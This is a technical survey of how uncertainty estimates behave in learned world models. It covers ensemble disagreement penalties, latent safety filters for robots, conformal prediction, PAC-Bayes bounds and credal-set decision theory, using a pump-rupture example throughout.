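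All of this requires $u$ to be at least as large as the true error at every state and action. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that nobody can calculate the true error, since the real dynamics are unknown. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the theory also requires knowing how much reward the policy would earn from each state of the real environment, which isn't available either. In practice, methods replace the bound with a heuristic based on an ensemble. MOPO used the largest variance that any member predicts, and many similar later methods use the members' disagreement.

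MOReL, another method from 2020, classes a state as unknown if pairs of ensemble members differ too much about it. It trains the policy in a pessimistic model that discourages leaving the known region, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This method has the same weakness when the members share an error.

In the pump example, suppose a run above the rated pressure earns a reward of 1 and a rupture subtracts 100. If all five members are copies of A, the predicted average reward for a run is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. The disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero for any $\lambda$, and the planner chooses the run. If C is true, the average reward is $-49$.

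### Does disagreement track the error?

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a penalty of this type on the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. The five members of its ensemble predict the robot's next state, and the learner subtracts their disagreement from the reward. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.90, higher than the rank correlation between step count and error.

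But the disagreement was far too small. If it measured the error correctly, and errors were normally distributed, the true value would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time. It did so 16% of the time after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. A larger $\lambda$ could make up for a constant shortfall, but the shortfall varied. Singh had to multiply the released model's disagreement by 6.6 to get the right coverage at one step, but ensembles rebuilt from the published description needed a factor of only 2.6. Over 100 steps the factors were 31 and 13. Disagreement that ranks errors correctly is enough to decide which of two plans to distrust more, but the MOPO theorem requires the size of the error.

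The design is part of the cause. The five members share one large network, which holds 89% of each member's parameters, and differ only in small output layers. The released code also feeds the members' average prediction back into all of them, which keeps their errors from drifting apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Ensembles of three fully separate networks, also run this way, reached 48% on robot data they hadn't trained on, still well short of 68%. Singh tested one robot with one gait and trained no policies, so the effect of the error on an actual controller is unknown.

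Disagreement can also stop being a useful way to rank errors when the agent acts unusually. Vakalis compared five separately initialised versions of a latent world model on the running robot. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy for the task, and 0.03 when the actions were random. Adding a term for distance from the training data helped slightly on the models used to design the combined score, but made the ranking slightly worse on two other families of models.

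In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started Dreamer, a widely used latent world model, from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks and had it imagine 50 steps ahead. The ensemble's disagreement began high and soon fell to its normal level, while the gap between the imagined and real positions of the robot's body kept growing. The model also consistently overestimated rewards during these runs. They attribute the fall in disagreement to the imagined path drifting back towards states the training data covered well, where the members agree, though they acknowledge that the evidence for this drift is mostly visual. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore fade after the first few steps, when the imagined path had already diverged from the real one.

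Disagreement rises with error more reliably in models that predict joint angles and speeds directly, because their predictions become unstable in unfamiliar states. Much of the early evidence for ensemble penalties came from such models.

Other learned estimates of uncertainty have similar problems. Each member of the Robotic World Model outputs a variance for the randomness in the robot's motion, and Singh found that the loss function drives this variance towards zero. The code draws a sample from the forecast and penalises its squared distance from the observed value $y$. For a forecast with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average penalty is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma = 0$ however noisy the robot's motion is.

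Some methods train a single network to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty. Young cites a 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not push such a network towards a faithful estimate. Young also notes that at least one popular estimator uses a formula that makes its uncertainty shrink as data accumulate. This would be wrong for the hidden bit at every sample size.

### Safety filters for learned world models

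A safety filter watches the actions that another controller proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. The current designs for robots that work from camera images run on latent world models. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one called UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar situations as failures. A classifier $\ell(z)$ is negative when the latent state $z$ looks like a failure. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and its disagreement gives an uncertainty $u$. UNISafe combines them in one margin,

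$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The margin is negative if the state looks like a failure or if the disagreement exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. When the proposed action would bring this value too close to zero, a fallback policy takes over.

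UNISafe includes the uncertainty term because a world model can wrongly predict an escape from danger. In one example, a simulated car drives into a hazard missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car teleports to safety. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) makes the same point about the fallback policy, which also learns inside the model and can exploit its errors. It keeps UNISafe's uncertainty term and adds worst-case disturbances to the predicted states, an approach related to robust planning.

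Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran the test from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the members' predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

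UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. The version that used plain variance failed about as often and left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues attribute the unfinished runs to the variance including ordinary randomness, which makes the filter intervene too often. UNISafe also reduced failures on a real robot arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower, when they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower.

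Seo and colleagues set the threshold with held-out data from familiar situations. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses a hazard. In a test with a simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. Seo and colleagues state that they have no guarantee for the system as a whole.

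Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe on a simulated car. They trained the world model on ordinary ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and the score stayed below the threshold until the collision. The score depends only on the latent state and the action, and the slippery zone didn't change those enough to make the members disagree. Similarly, five networks trained only on sound casings would give the same forecast for a corroded casing that looked identical to a sound one.

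UNISafe had the opposite problem in a simulated robot-arm task. Under shifted conditions it had the fewest failures of the filters tested, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the robot then observes. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of nearby latent states it considers, and it judges the proposed action by the worst of them. In 480 runs on a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, it did especially well when the world model received delayed images. The best of the other filters prevented half as many failures. UNISafe did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, because that action was unlike its training data.

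Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. The method helps when small errors come before the harm, as when a car starts to move too fast, but it would have nothing to react to if a casing held until it burst.

All these filters also depend on what information the latent state keeps. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share the same latent state, in which case the filter must treat them alike. If the latent state leaves out a hairline crack in the pump's casing, every ensemble member that uses it will make the same forecast whether or not the casing is cracked. Engineers can calibrate the filter so that it rarely accepts a failure, but it will then also block the sound pump.

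## Can held-out data turn a learned model's uncertainty into a guarantee?

Singh had to multiply an ensemble's disagreement by 6.6 before it matched a robot model's one-step errors. Conformal prediction uses held-out data, which the model didn't train on, to find this kind of correction, and it comes with a proof of how often the corrected prediction will hold. The proof requires future cases to resemble the held-out ones, but it doesn't require an accurate model or a true theory. A controller that acts on the predictions can change which cases arise, so the resemblance may fail.

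### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a learned model predicts the peak pressure of each pump run, and the owner wants an upper limit that the real peak exceeds on at most 1% of runs. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version of the method, split conformal prediction. For the pump it works as follows:

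1. Set aside a calibration set of $n = 999$ runs that played no part in training.
2. Give each run a score that is larger when the prediction is worse. Here the score is the real peak minus the predicted peak, so a high score means a dangerous underestimate.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted miss rate. For $\alpha = 0.01$ that is the 990th smallest. Suppose it is 1.5 bar.
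4. Add this margin to each new prediction. If the model predicts 14 bar, the upper limit is 15.5 bar.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new run is like the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The limit holds whenever the score is among the lowest 990, which happens with probability 99%, and ties can only raise that probability. With 98 calibration runs, the rule would require the 99th smallest of 98 scores, so the margin would be infinite. A finite 99% limit therefore needs at least 99 calibration runs.

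"Like the other 999" means that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the runs of a pump that ruptures on exactly every 200th run are not, because their order matters.

A bad model makes the margin wide, but the guarantee still holds. If the model's errors reach 9 bar, the margin might be 9 bar and the owner could approve almost nothing. Angelopoulos and Bates also divide each error by a measure of uncertainty, such as an ensemble's disagreement, before ranking the errors. The margin is then wider where the members disagree more, which is useful if the errors tend to be larger there.

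### An average over contexts, calibration sets and decisions

The 99% is an average over all runs, so the misses can be concentrated in one kind of run. Suppose five of the 999 calibration runs were above the rated pressure, and the model underestimated the peak badly on all five. The other 994 runs had smaller errors, so the 990th score comes from one of them. The limit then fails on every run above the rated pressure, but the guarantee still holds because such runs are rare. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example in which a doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%.

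The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. If the engineers use 99 runs and take the largest score as the margin, about 37% of such calibration sets give a margin that covers fewer than 99% of future runs. An owner who wants 95% confidence that a particular margin covers at least 99% of future runs would need the largest of 299 scores.

The failure rate can be higher among approved runs than among all proposed runs. Suppose the casing is known to hold up to 16 bar and the controller approves a run only if the upper limit on its pressure is below that. The probability that a proposed run is approved and then bursts the casing is at most 1%. But if the controller approves only one proposal in ten, up to 10% of the approved runs could burst the casing.

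### Why no method covers every context

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can usefully guarantee 99% coverage in every context, known as conditional coverage, without assumptions about the distribution. A method that achieves it for all distributions must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every context that has zero probability on its own, because no finite dataset can rule out an abrupt change at exactly that context.

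Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every group of contexts that makes up at least a fraction $\delta$ of cases. A crude way to get this is to keep the overall miss rate at or below $\alpha\delta$, so that no such group can have a miss rate above $\alpha$. They proved that, for continuous contexts, no method can do essentially better. For 99% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of cases, the overall coverage must be 99.99%, which takes at least 9,999 calibration runs and a very wide margin.

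Engineers can do better if they name the groups in advance. They could calibrate separately on runs above the rated pressure. This takes at least 99 such runs, about 50 of which would burst the casing if theory C is true. They could also use overlapping groups, such as all contexts within some distance of a given one, but the impossibility result applies again when the contexts have more than about twice as many dimensions as there are data points. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 dimensions, so with images of that size as contexts, the result applies to any dataset with fewer than about 6,000 data points.

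A guarantee for named groups also covers a declared set of distributions. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) explains that coverage over a class of weighting functions on contexts holds under any shift those functions describe, provided that the distribution of outcomes for each context stays the same.

### Conformal risk control

An owner may care more about expected damage than about whether a limit holds. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to any loss between 0 and a maximum $B$ that never rises as a control setting $\lambda$ becomes more cautious. If $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the calibration set, the engineers choose the least cautious setting for which

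$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss on the next exchangeable case is then at most $\alpha$. The term $B/(n+1)$ allows for the worst possible loss on that case.

Suppose the engineers burst 999 casings on a rig and record each one's burst pressure. The loss is 1 if a casing would burst at a given pressure cap, and 0 otherwise. The rule picks the highest cap at which at most nine of the 999 casings would have burst. The next casing from the same production line then has at most a 1% chance of bursting at the cap, whichever theory of steel is true.

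This works because lowering the cap never causes a casing to burst. If a low cap could also cause harm, for example by leaving the pump with too little coolant, the loss would no longer be monotone. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to $B$. Replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee but can be very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires the procedure to be stable, which roughly means that leaving out one data point hardly changes the risk.

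### PAC-Bayes bounds

Conformal methods correct one fixed model, whereas PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds let engineers use the same data to choose among many predictors and to bound the error of their choice. The bounds apply to a randomised predictor, which draws a rule $h$ from a distribution $\rho$ for each decision.

The engineers first fix a distribution $\pi$ over the rules, called the prior, without looking at the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a standard version due to Catoni. For $m$ independent data points, a loss between 0 and $C$, and a number $\lambda > 0$ fixed in advance, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $\rho$ at once:

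$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\left[L(h) - \hat L(h)\right] \le \frac{\lambda C^2}{8m} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

Here $L(h)$ is the rule's expected loss on new data from the same distribution, and $\hat L(h)$ is its average loss on the observed data. The KL divergence term loosens the bound as the posterior moves away from the prior.

The prior doesn't have to contain a true theory, because it ranges over rules for making decisions and the bound compares each rule's past and future losses. A poor prior makes the bound loose but not false. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) compares the prior to an initial guess, which must be close to a good predictor for the bound to be small.

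Suppose the engineers have 10,000 recorded runs and three rules for approving runs, each with a prior weight of one third. A rule has a loss of 1 when it approves a run that bursts the casing. If they choose one rule, the KL divergence is $\ln 3$, and with the best $\lambda$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the right-hand side is 1.4 percentage points. If the chosen rule had a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the right-hand side would be 6 points, which is loose but still informative, whereas the plausible set of Bengio and colleagues needed an almost unusable cut-off to protect a theory with that weight. Variants of the bound for very small losses are much tighter, giving about 0.1 points for the three rules if the chosen rule approved no bursts.

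The distribution $\rho$ that minimizes the bound weights each rule by its prior times $e^{-\lambda \hat L(h)}$. This has the form of the tempered posterior that Grünwald and van Ommen used, with a bounded loss in place of the log-likelihood. The bound covers only the average loss over $\rho$, so it can be low even when $\rho$ gives a small weight to an unsafe rule.

### When the policy changes the data

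Conformal and PAC-Bayes guarantees apply to the distribution that produced the data. In the earlier example, if an operator rarely exceeded the rated pressure during calibration and a new controller exceeds it on half its runs, coverage falls from 99% to about 50%.

In this example only the mix of contexts changes. A run at a given pressure is as dangerous as before. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) formalises the case where the new mix depends on the training data, as it does when a designer uses a model to choose what to test next. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, warn that choosing a policy by its conformal sets voids their guarantee. They instead use data from an existing safe policy $\pi_0$ to limit a new policy $\pi$, using the identity

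$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\text{loss}\right],$$

where $a$ is the action and $x$ the context. They cap the ratio at a number $\beta$ and use a version of conformal risk control to find how high the cap can go.

Suppose the operator exceeds the rated pressure on 1% of runs and C is true. With $\beta = 2$, the new controller may exceed it on at most 2% of runs, so its chance of rupture is at most 1%, which is the owner's limit. The method doesn't require knowing about C, but the operator's runs must include some ruptures. If the operator never exceeds the rated pressure, the ratio is infinite for any controller that does, and the data contain no information about higher pressures. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same.

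That assumption can fail because people and other machines react to a new policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches. The car's predictor ignored this reaction, and the planner drew a tube around the pedestrian's predicted path that was meant to contain the real path 90% of the time.

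With ordinary split conformal prediction, calibrated on a pedestrian who didn't react, coverage was near zero. Recalibrating after every policy change wasn't enough either, since coverage still collapsed in the early rounds and recovered only when the policy settled. Their own method kept it at the target by widening the tube before each change. If $q$ is the calibrated radius under the old policy, the new radius is at least

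$$q + \beta_T \lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert,$$

where $\beta_T$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's controls. The guarantee needs a valid $\beta_T$, so an assumption about human behaviour comes back in. They also tested drones that had learned to avoid each other. There the shift was small, and all the methods avoided every collision.

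### Adjusting the margin after each miss

Another approach gives up on predicting the shift. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) updates the working miss rate $\alpha_t$ after every case, with a step size $\gamma$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next interval. Since $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, adding up the updates shows that the long-run miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most about $1/(\gamma T)$ after $T$ cases. This holds for any data whatever, including the alternating sequence that defeated the coin-flip learner.

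This guarantee is weak for a pump. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the bound after 1,000 runs is 20 percentage points. The misses may also occur together, and the method becomes more cautious only after a miss, which could mean a burst casing. In simulations with a sudden shift and a 90% target, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports that existing adaptive methods averaged 91% to 96% coverage in one setting but struggled to adapt after the shift. Its own method, which also revises past predictions, stayed close to the target with narrower intervals.

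### Planning with calibrated world models

Recent robot planners put conformal margins around a latent world model's predictions. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated parking. It scores each of 1,000 calibration trajectories by the largest error over the whole planning horizon, so a single margin covers the entire path with 95% probability. A shield then rejects any plan whose predicted path, with this margin added, touches an obstacle, and falls back on a stopping manoeuvre.

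The full system had no violations in 288 trials, but its true violation rate could be about 1%. Without the margin, unsafe episodes reappeared in two of the three settings. Without the shield, 34% of tractor-trailer episodes were unsafe.

Kim and colleagues point out that the 95% applies to one exchangeable trajectory, not to all the candidates the planner examines. For the tractor-trailer, the planner examines 640 candidates in each of six rounds. If 5% of them would leave their tubes, 192 candidates per decision are misleading, and the planner favours the candidates that look best. The calibration trajectories came from recorded controllers, so the planner's chosen path may not be exchangeable with them. The margin also covers only errors in predicted motion, not errors in the obstacle map that the system decodes from the image.

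Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, calibrate the world model's one-step error instead, and compute how errors could build up under feedback control. To keep the total failure probability below $\delta$ over $T$ steps, they allow a failure probability of at most $\delta/T$ at each step. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 20 steps, this requires at least 399 held-out transitions. They also calibrate the classifier that recognises unsafe states. They tested each task in simulation from 35 random starts and goals.

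| Share of runs that met the safety constraint | Arm with a joint limit | Cube with a height limit | Rope around an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated robust planner | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same planner without the robust margins | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |

The margins helped on the cube and the rope, but the proof assumes that the errors the robot meets while following its plans are exchangeable with the calibration errors. To support this assumption, Nath and colleagues collect calibration data from varied random runs and keep the planner inside a region of latent states that resembles those data. Even inside that region, a planner can be biased toward actions whose consequences the model mispredicts.

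## What changes when a belief is a set of probability distributions?

Calibration needs held-out cases that resemble the future ones, and the engineers may have no runs above the rated pressure to calibrate on. They still have theories A, B and C, but they gave them equal starting weights only by convention. They can keep every possible weighting instead of picking one. Their belief is then a set of distributions, and the chance of rupture ranges from 0.001 under A to 0.5 under C.

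### Credal sets, lower expectations and maximin

A credal set is closed and convex. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary. If $P$ is the set and $f$ is a payoff that depends on what happens, the lower and upper expectations are

$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in P} E_p(f), \qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{p \in P} E_p(f).$$

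The earlier payoffs were 1 for a run above the rated pressure and −100 for a rupture. They give a lower expectation of −49, under theory C, and an upper expectation of 0.9, under theory A. The engineers needn't check mixtures of the three theories, because a mixture's expected payoff is the weighted average of the theories' payoffs and so can't be lower than the lowest of them. Under maximin, they choose the option with the highest lower expectation. If a run at or below the rated pressure earns 0 and never causes a rupture, its lower expectation is 0, so they choose that.

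Partial knowledge can also produce a set of distributions without anybody choosing theories. Suppose two relief valves each have a 1% chance of failing, and nobody knows whether their failures are linked. The chance that both fail then lies between 0 and 1%, by a standard inequality given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). In the worst case, 1%, the second valve adds no protection. An engineer who assumes independence gets 0.01%, but tests on single valves don't support that assumption.

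Knight left open how to write down the kind of uncertainty that can't be measured. Keynes argued in the same year, 1921, that some probabilities can't even be ranked against each other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Historical appendix*). From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi defended credal sets as the considered judgement of someone who sees the evidence clearly and finds that it doesn't justify a single number. He wanted the sets to be convex because a person torn between two distributions shouldn't rule out averages of them as ways to settle the conflict. The statistician Peter Walley built a full theory of statistics on such ideas in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, which did much to give the field its name.

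Levi's averages can correlate failures that the original theories treat as independent. Suppose two pumps fail independently, each with probability 1/3 under one theory and 2/3 under another. An even mixture of the theories gives a probability of 5/18 that both fail, whereas independence would give 1/4. This doesn't affect the lower expectation, which depends only on the original theories.

Levi and Walley both distinguished having no single correct probability from not knowing which probability is correct. The second case matters for a safety guarantee, because the guarantee is about the real pump.

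### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices many people make that no single probability distribution can explain. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player draws one ball, and each of four bets pays 1 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins on | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Black | 0 | 2/3 |
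| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer both I to II and IV to III. If $r$, $b$ and $y$ are the probabilities of the three colours, someone who maximises expected payoff and prefers I to II must have $r > b$. Preferring IV to III requires $b + y > r + y$, so $b > r$. No distribution meets both conditions.

Maximin over a credal set produces both preferences. The set in the table fixes $r$ at 1/3 and lets $b$ take any value from 0 to 2/3, with $y$ making up the rest. Bet I then has a greater lower expectation than II, and IV has a greater one than III. The same preferences follow from any set that fixes $r$ at 1/3 and includes values of $b$ both below and above 1/3.

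The urn is better evidence that such choices can be coherent than that people reason with sets of distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people made these choices less often than economists usually suppose. It also cites Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who argued in 2009 that players may suspect anyone offering a bet of having an advantage, which a model with a single prior can express. In a two-stage version, where the player learns something about the ball before choosing, a player who follows maximin can end up rejecting their own earlier plan. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve this problem.

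### The axioms behind maximin

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out exactly which preferences amount to maximin. They consider acts, which assign a lottery over outcomes to each possible state of the world, and mixtures of acts, such as flipping a coin to decide between two bets. They impose six conditions:

- Weak order: the decision-maker can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
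- Certainty-independence: mixing two acts, in the same proportion, with an act whose result is the same in every state doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, then some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
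- Uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the decision-maker strictly prefers some act to some other.

They proved that the first five conditions hold if and only if, for some utility function and some non-empty closed convex set of distributions, the decision-maker ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The sixth condition makes the set unique.

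The second condition separates this from ordinary expected utility. The classical independence axiom requires the preference between two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with any third act, and Ellsberg's players violate it. Take bets I and II, and let a coin flip decide whether the player holds that bet or a bet on yellow. If the ball is red or yellow, the first mixture wins half the time, so it gives half bet III's chance of winning. The second mixture gives half bet IV's chance. Classical independence therefore requires anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV.

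Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. Bets on black and on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but a coin flip between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the proportions. An act with the same result in every state can't provide this hedge, so their weaker axiom covers mixing only with such acts.

The theorem derives the set from the decision-maker's preferences. It gives no reason to think the set contains the truth, and someone could satisfy every axiom with a set that leaves out theory C. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention another interpretation, closer to what the pump's owner needs, in which the set consists of the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Their rule is then the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for cases where no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it.

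### What the lower expectation guarantees

Because $\underline{E}(f)$ is the minimum of $E_p(f)$ over $P$, we have $E_p(f) \ge \underline{E}(f)$ for every $p$ in $P$, whatever weight anyone would give to $p$. Some member of $P$ attains this minimum, so no larger lower bound holds for the whole set.

The inequality may not hold for a distribution outside the set. If the set is closed and convex, then for every distribution $q$ outside it, some payoff has an expected value under $q$ that is below its floor. Gilboa and Schmeidler use this fact to prove that their set is unique. For the pump, if the true rupture chance is above C's 0.5, the expected value of a run is below its floor. If the true chance is 0.0005, which is also outside the set, the floor on a run still holds, but the floor on an insurance policy that pays out after a rupture fails.

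If the set excludes the true distribution but has a member within total variation distance $d$ of it, the expected payoff is at most $d$ times the payoff range below the floor. The pump's payoffs run from −99 to 1, so a distance of 0.01 can put the expected payoff 1 below the floor, which is the entire payoff of a safe run.

Adding the floors for two subsystems gives a valid floor for both together, but it may be very loose, because the lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations and can be much higher. Adam Elga used a similar gap in 2010 to argue against representing beliefs as sets of probabilities. In a version of his example, a bookmaker offers two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each has a lower expectation of −10, so an agent who applies maximin to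 one bet at a time refuses both, although together they pay 5 for certain.

Elga argued that no decision rule for sets of distributions could forbid refusing both bets. Others pointed out that some rules do, and he acknowledged this in an erratum. Maximin accepts both bets if it compares whole plans. A guardrail that checks actions one at a time, like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, can't account for that kind of hedge.

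### Sets that never learn

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member and drop any member that gave the evidence a probability of zero. This fails for an engineer who starts from complete ignorance. Suppose only A and C are possible, and the set includes every weighting of them. The earlier evidence was 90 times as probable under A as under C, so Bayes' rule divides the odds on C by 90. But the initial odds ranged from zero to infinity, and dividing them all by 90 leaves the same range. The chance of rupture still runs from 0.001 to 0.5, and no amount of evidence that both theories allow will narrow it.

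A set containing every probability distribution blocks learning, a problem Levi discussed in 1980. Walley's answer was that such a set is a trivial model of a trivial state of knowledge, and that slightly narrower sets allow learning. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, goes further and argues that a lack of evidence never justifies a belief spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1. Such a belief also conflicts with plausible claims about confidence. For example, someone who holds it can't claim to be less sure of the proposition than of a certainty, because one distribution in the set assigns probability 1 to both.

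Walley's suggestion works for the pump if the engineers require each of the three theories to have a starting weight of at least 5%. The evidence then lowers the highest average chance of rupture over the set from 0.45 to 0.08. A second, independent body of evidence of the same strength would lower it to 0.002, within the owner's limit. However, with a minimum weight of one in a million, the first body of evidence leaves the highest chance near 0.5. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and that choice determines how much evidence the engineers need.

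Another remedy is to change the update rule to also remove weightings that gave the evidence a very small probability. If the engineers drop any weighting that gave the evidence less than a twentieth of the probability that the best weighting gave it, the highest chance of rupture falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this approach as promising but unfinished. The approach also brings back the risk that misleading data will remove the truth from the set.

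### Dilation

An observation can also make a belief less precise, which statisticians call dilation. Take a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads with an unknown probability $\theta$, anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both out of sight, independently, and reports that they match. Before the report, the chance that the fair coin landed heads was 1/2 for every $\theta$. After it, the chance is

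$$\frac{\tfrac12\theta}{\tfrac12\theta + \tfrac12(1-\theta)} = \theta,$$

which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the report had been that the coins differ, the chance would be $1-\theta$, which also covers the whole interval.

The same arithmetic applies to an untested crack detector. If exactly half the casings in a batch have cracks, and the detector is right with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, then after either reading the probability that the tested casing is cracked widens from 1/2 to the full interval [0, 1].

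Dilation can make a bettor avoid free information. Suppose a bet wins 2 if the fair coin landed heads and loses 1 otherwise. Before the report, the bet is worth 0.5, so a maximin bettor accepts it. After either report, its lower expectation is −1, so the bettor declines. The bettor would therefore pay not to hear the report. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single prior never expects to lose by receiving free information, but dilation means this result can fail for sets of distributions.

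The philosopher Roger White objected in 2010 that someone who knows their credence will become the whole interval whatever they learn should already have that credence. One reply is that the report is evidence for every member of the set except $\theta = 1/2$. If the second coin lands heads 90% of the time, a match is strong evidence that the fair coin also landed heads. Each member's forecast before the report also equals its average forecast afterwards, since $\tfrac12\theta + \tfrac12(1-\theta) = \tfrac12$. And the two reports lead to different sets, even though the interval for the fair coin is the same, because a large $\theta$ favours heads after a match and tails after a mismatch.

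These replies explain dilation but don't remove its cost to the bettor, which may be impossible to remove while keeping the sets. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note that anyone who accepts that fair coins exist and wants to rule out dilation must give up non-trivial lower and upper probabilities. Dilation also means that a narrow interval doesn't always reflect a lot of evidence, so its width isn't a reliable measure of how much engineers know.

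### Implausible members

Maximin gives a far-fetched member of the set as much influence as a likely one. This usually leads to excessive caution, but it can also lead to a reckless choice. Suppose the set gains a theory E, which nobody believes, under which the pump overheats at ordinary pressures and ruptures on 60% of runs, but never ruptures above the rated pressure. The lower expectation of an ordinary run falls to −60, while that of a run above the rated pressure is still −49, so the higher pressure is now the better choice under maximin. Because maximin rewards hedging, a coin flip between the two pressures would rank above either one, with a lower expectation of about −30.

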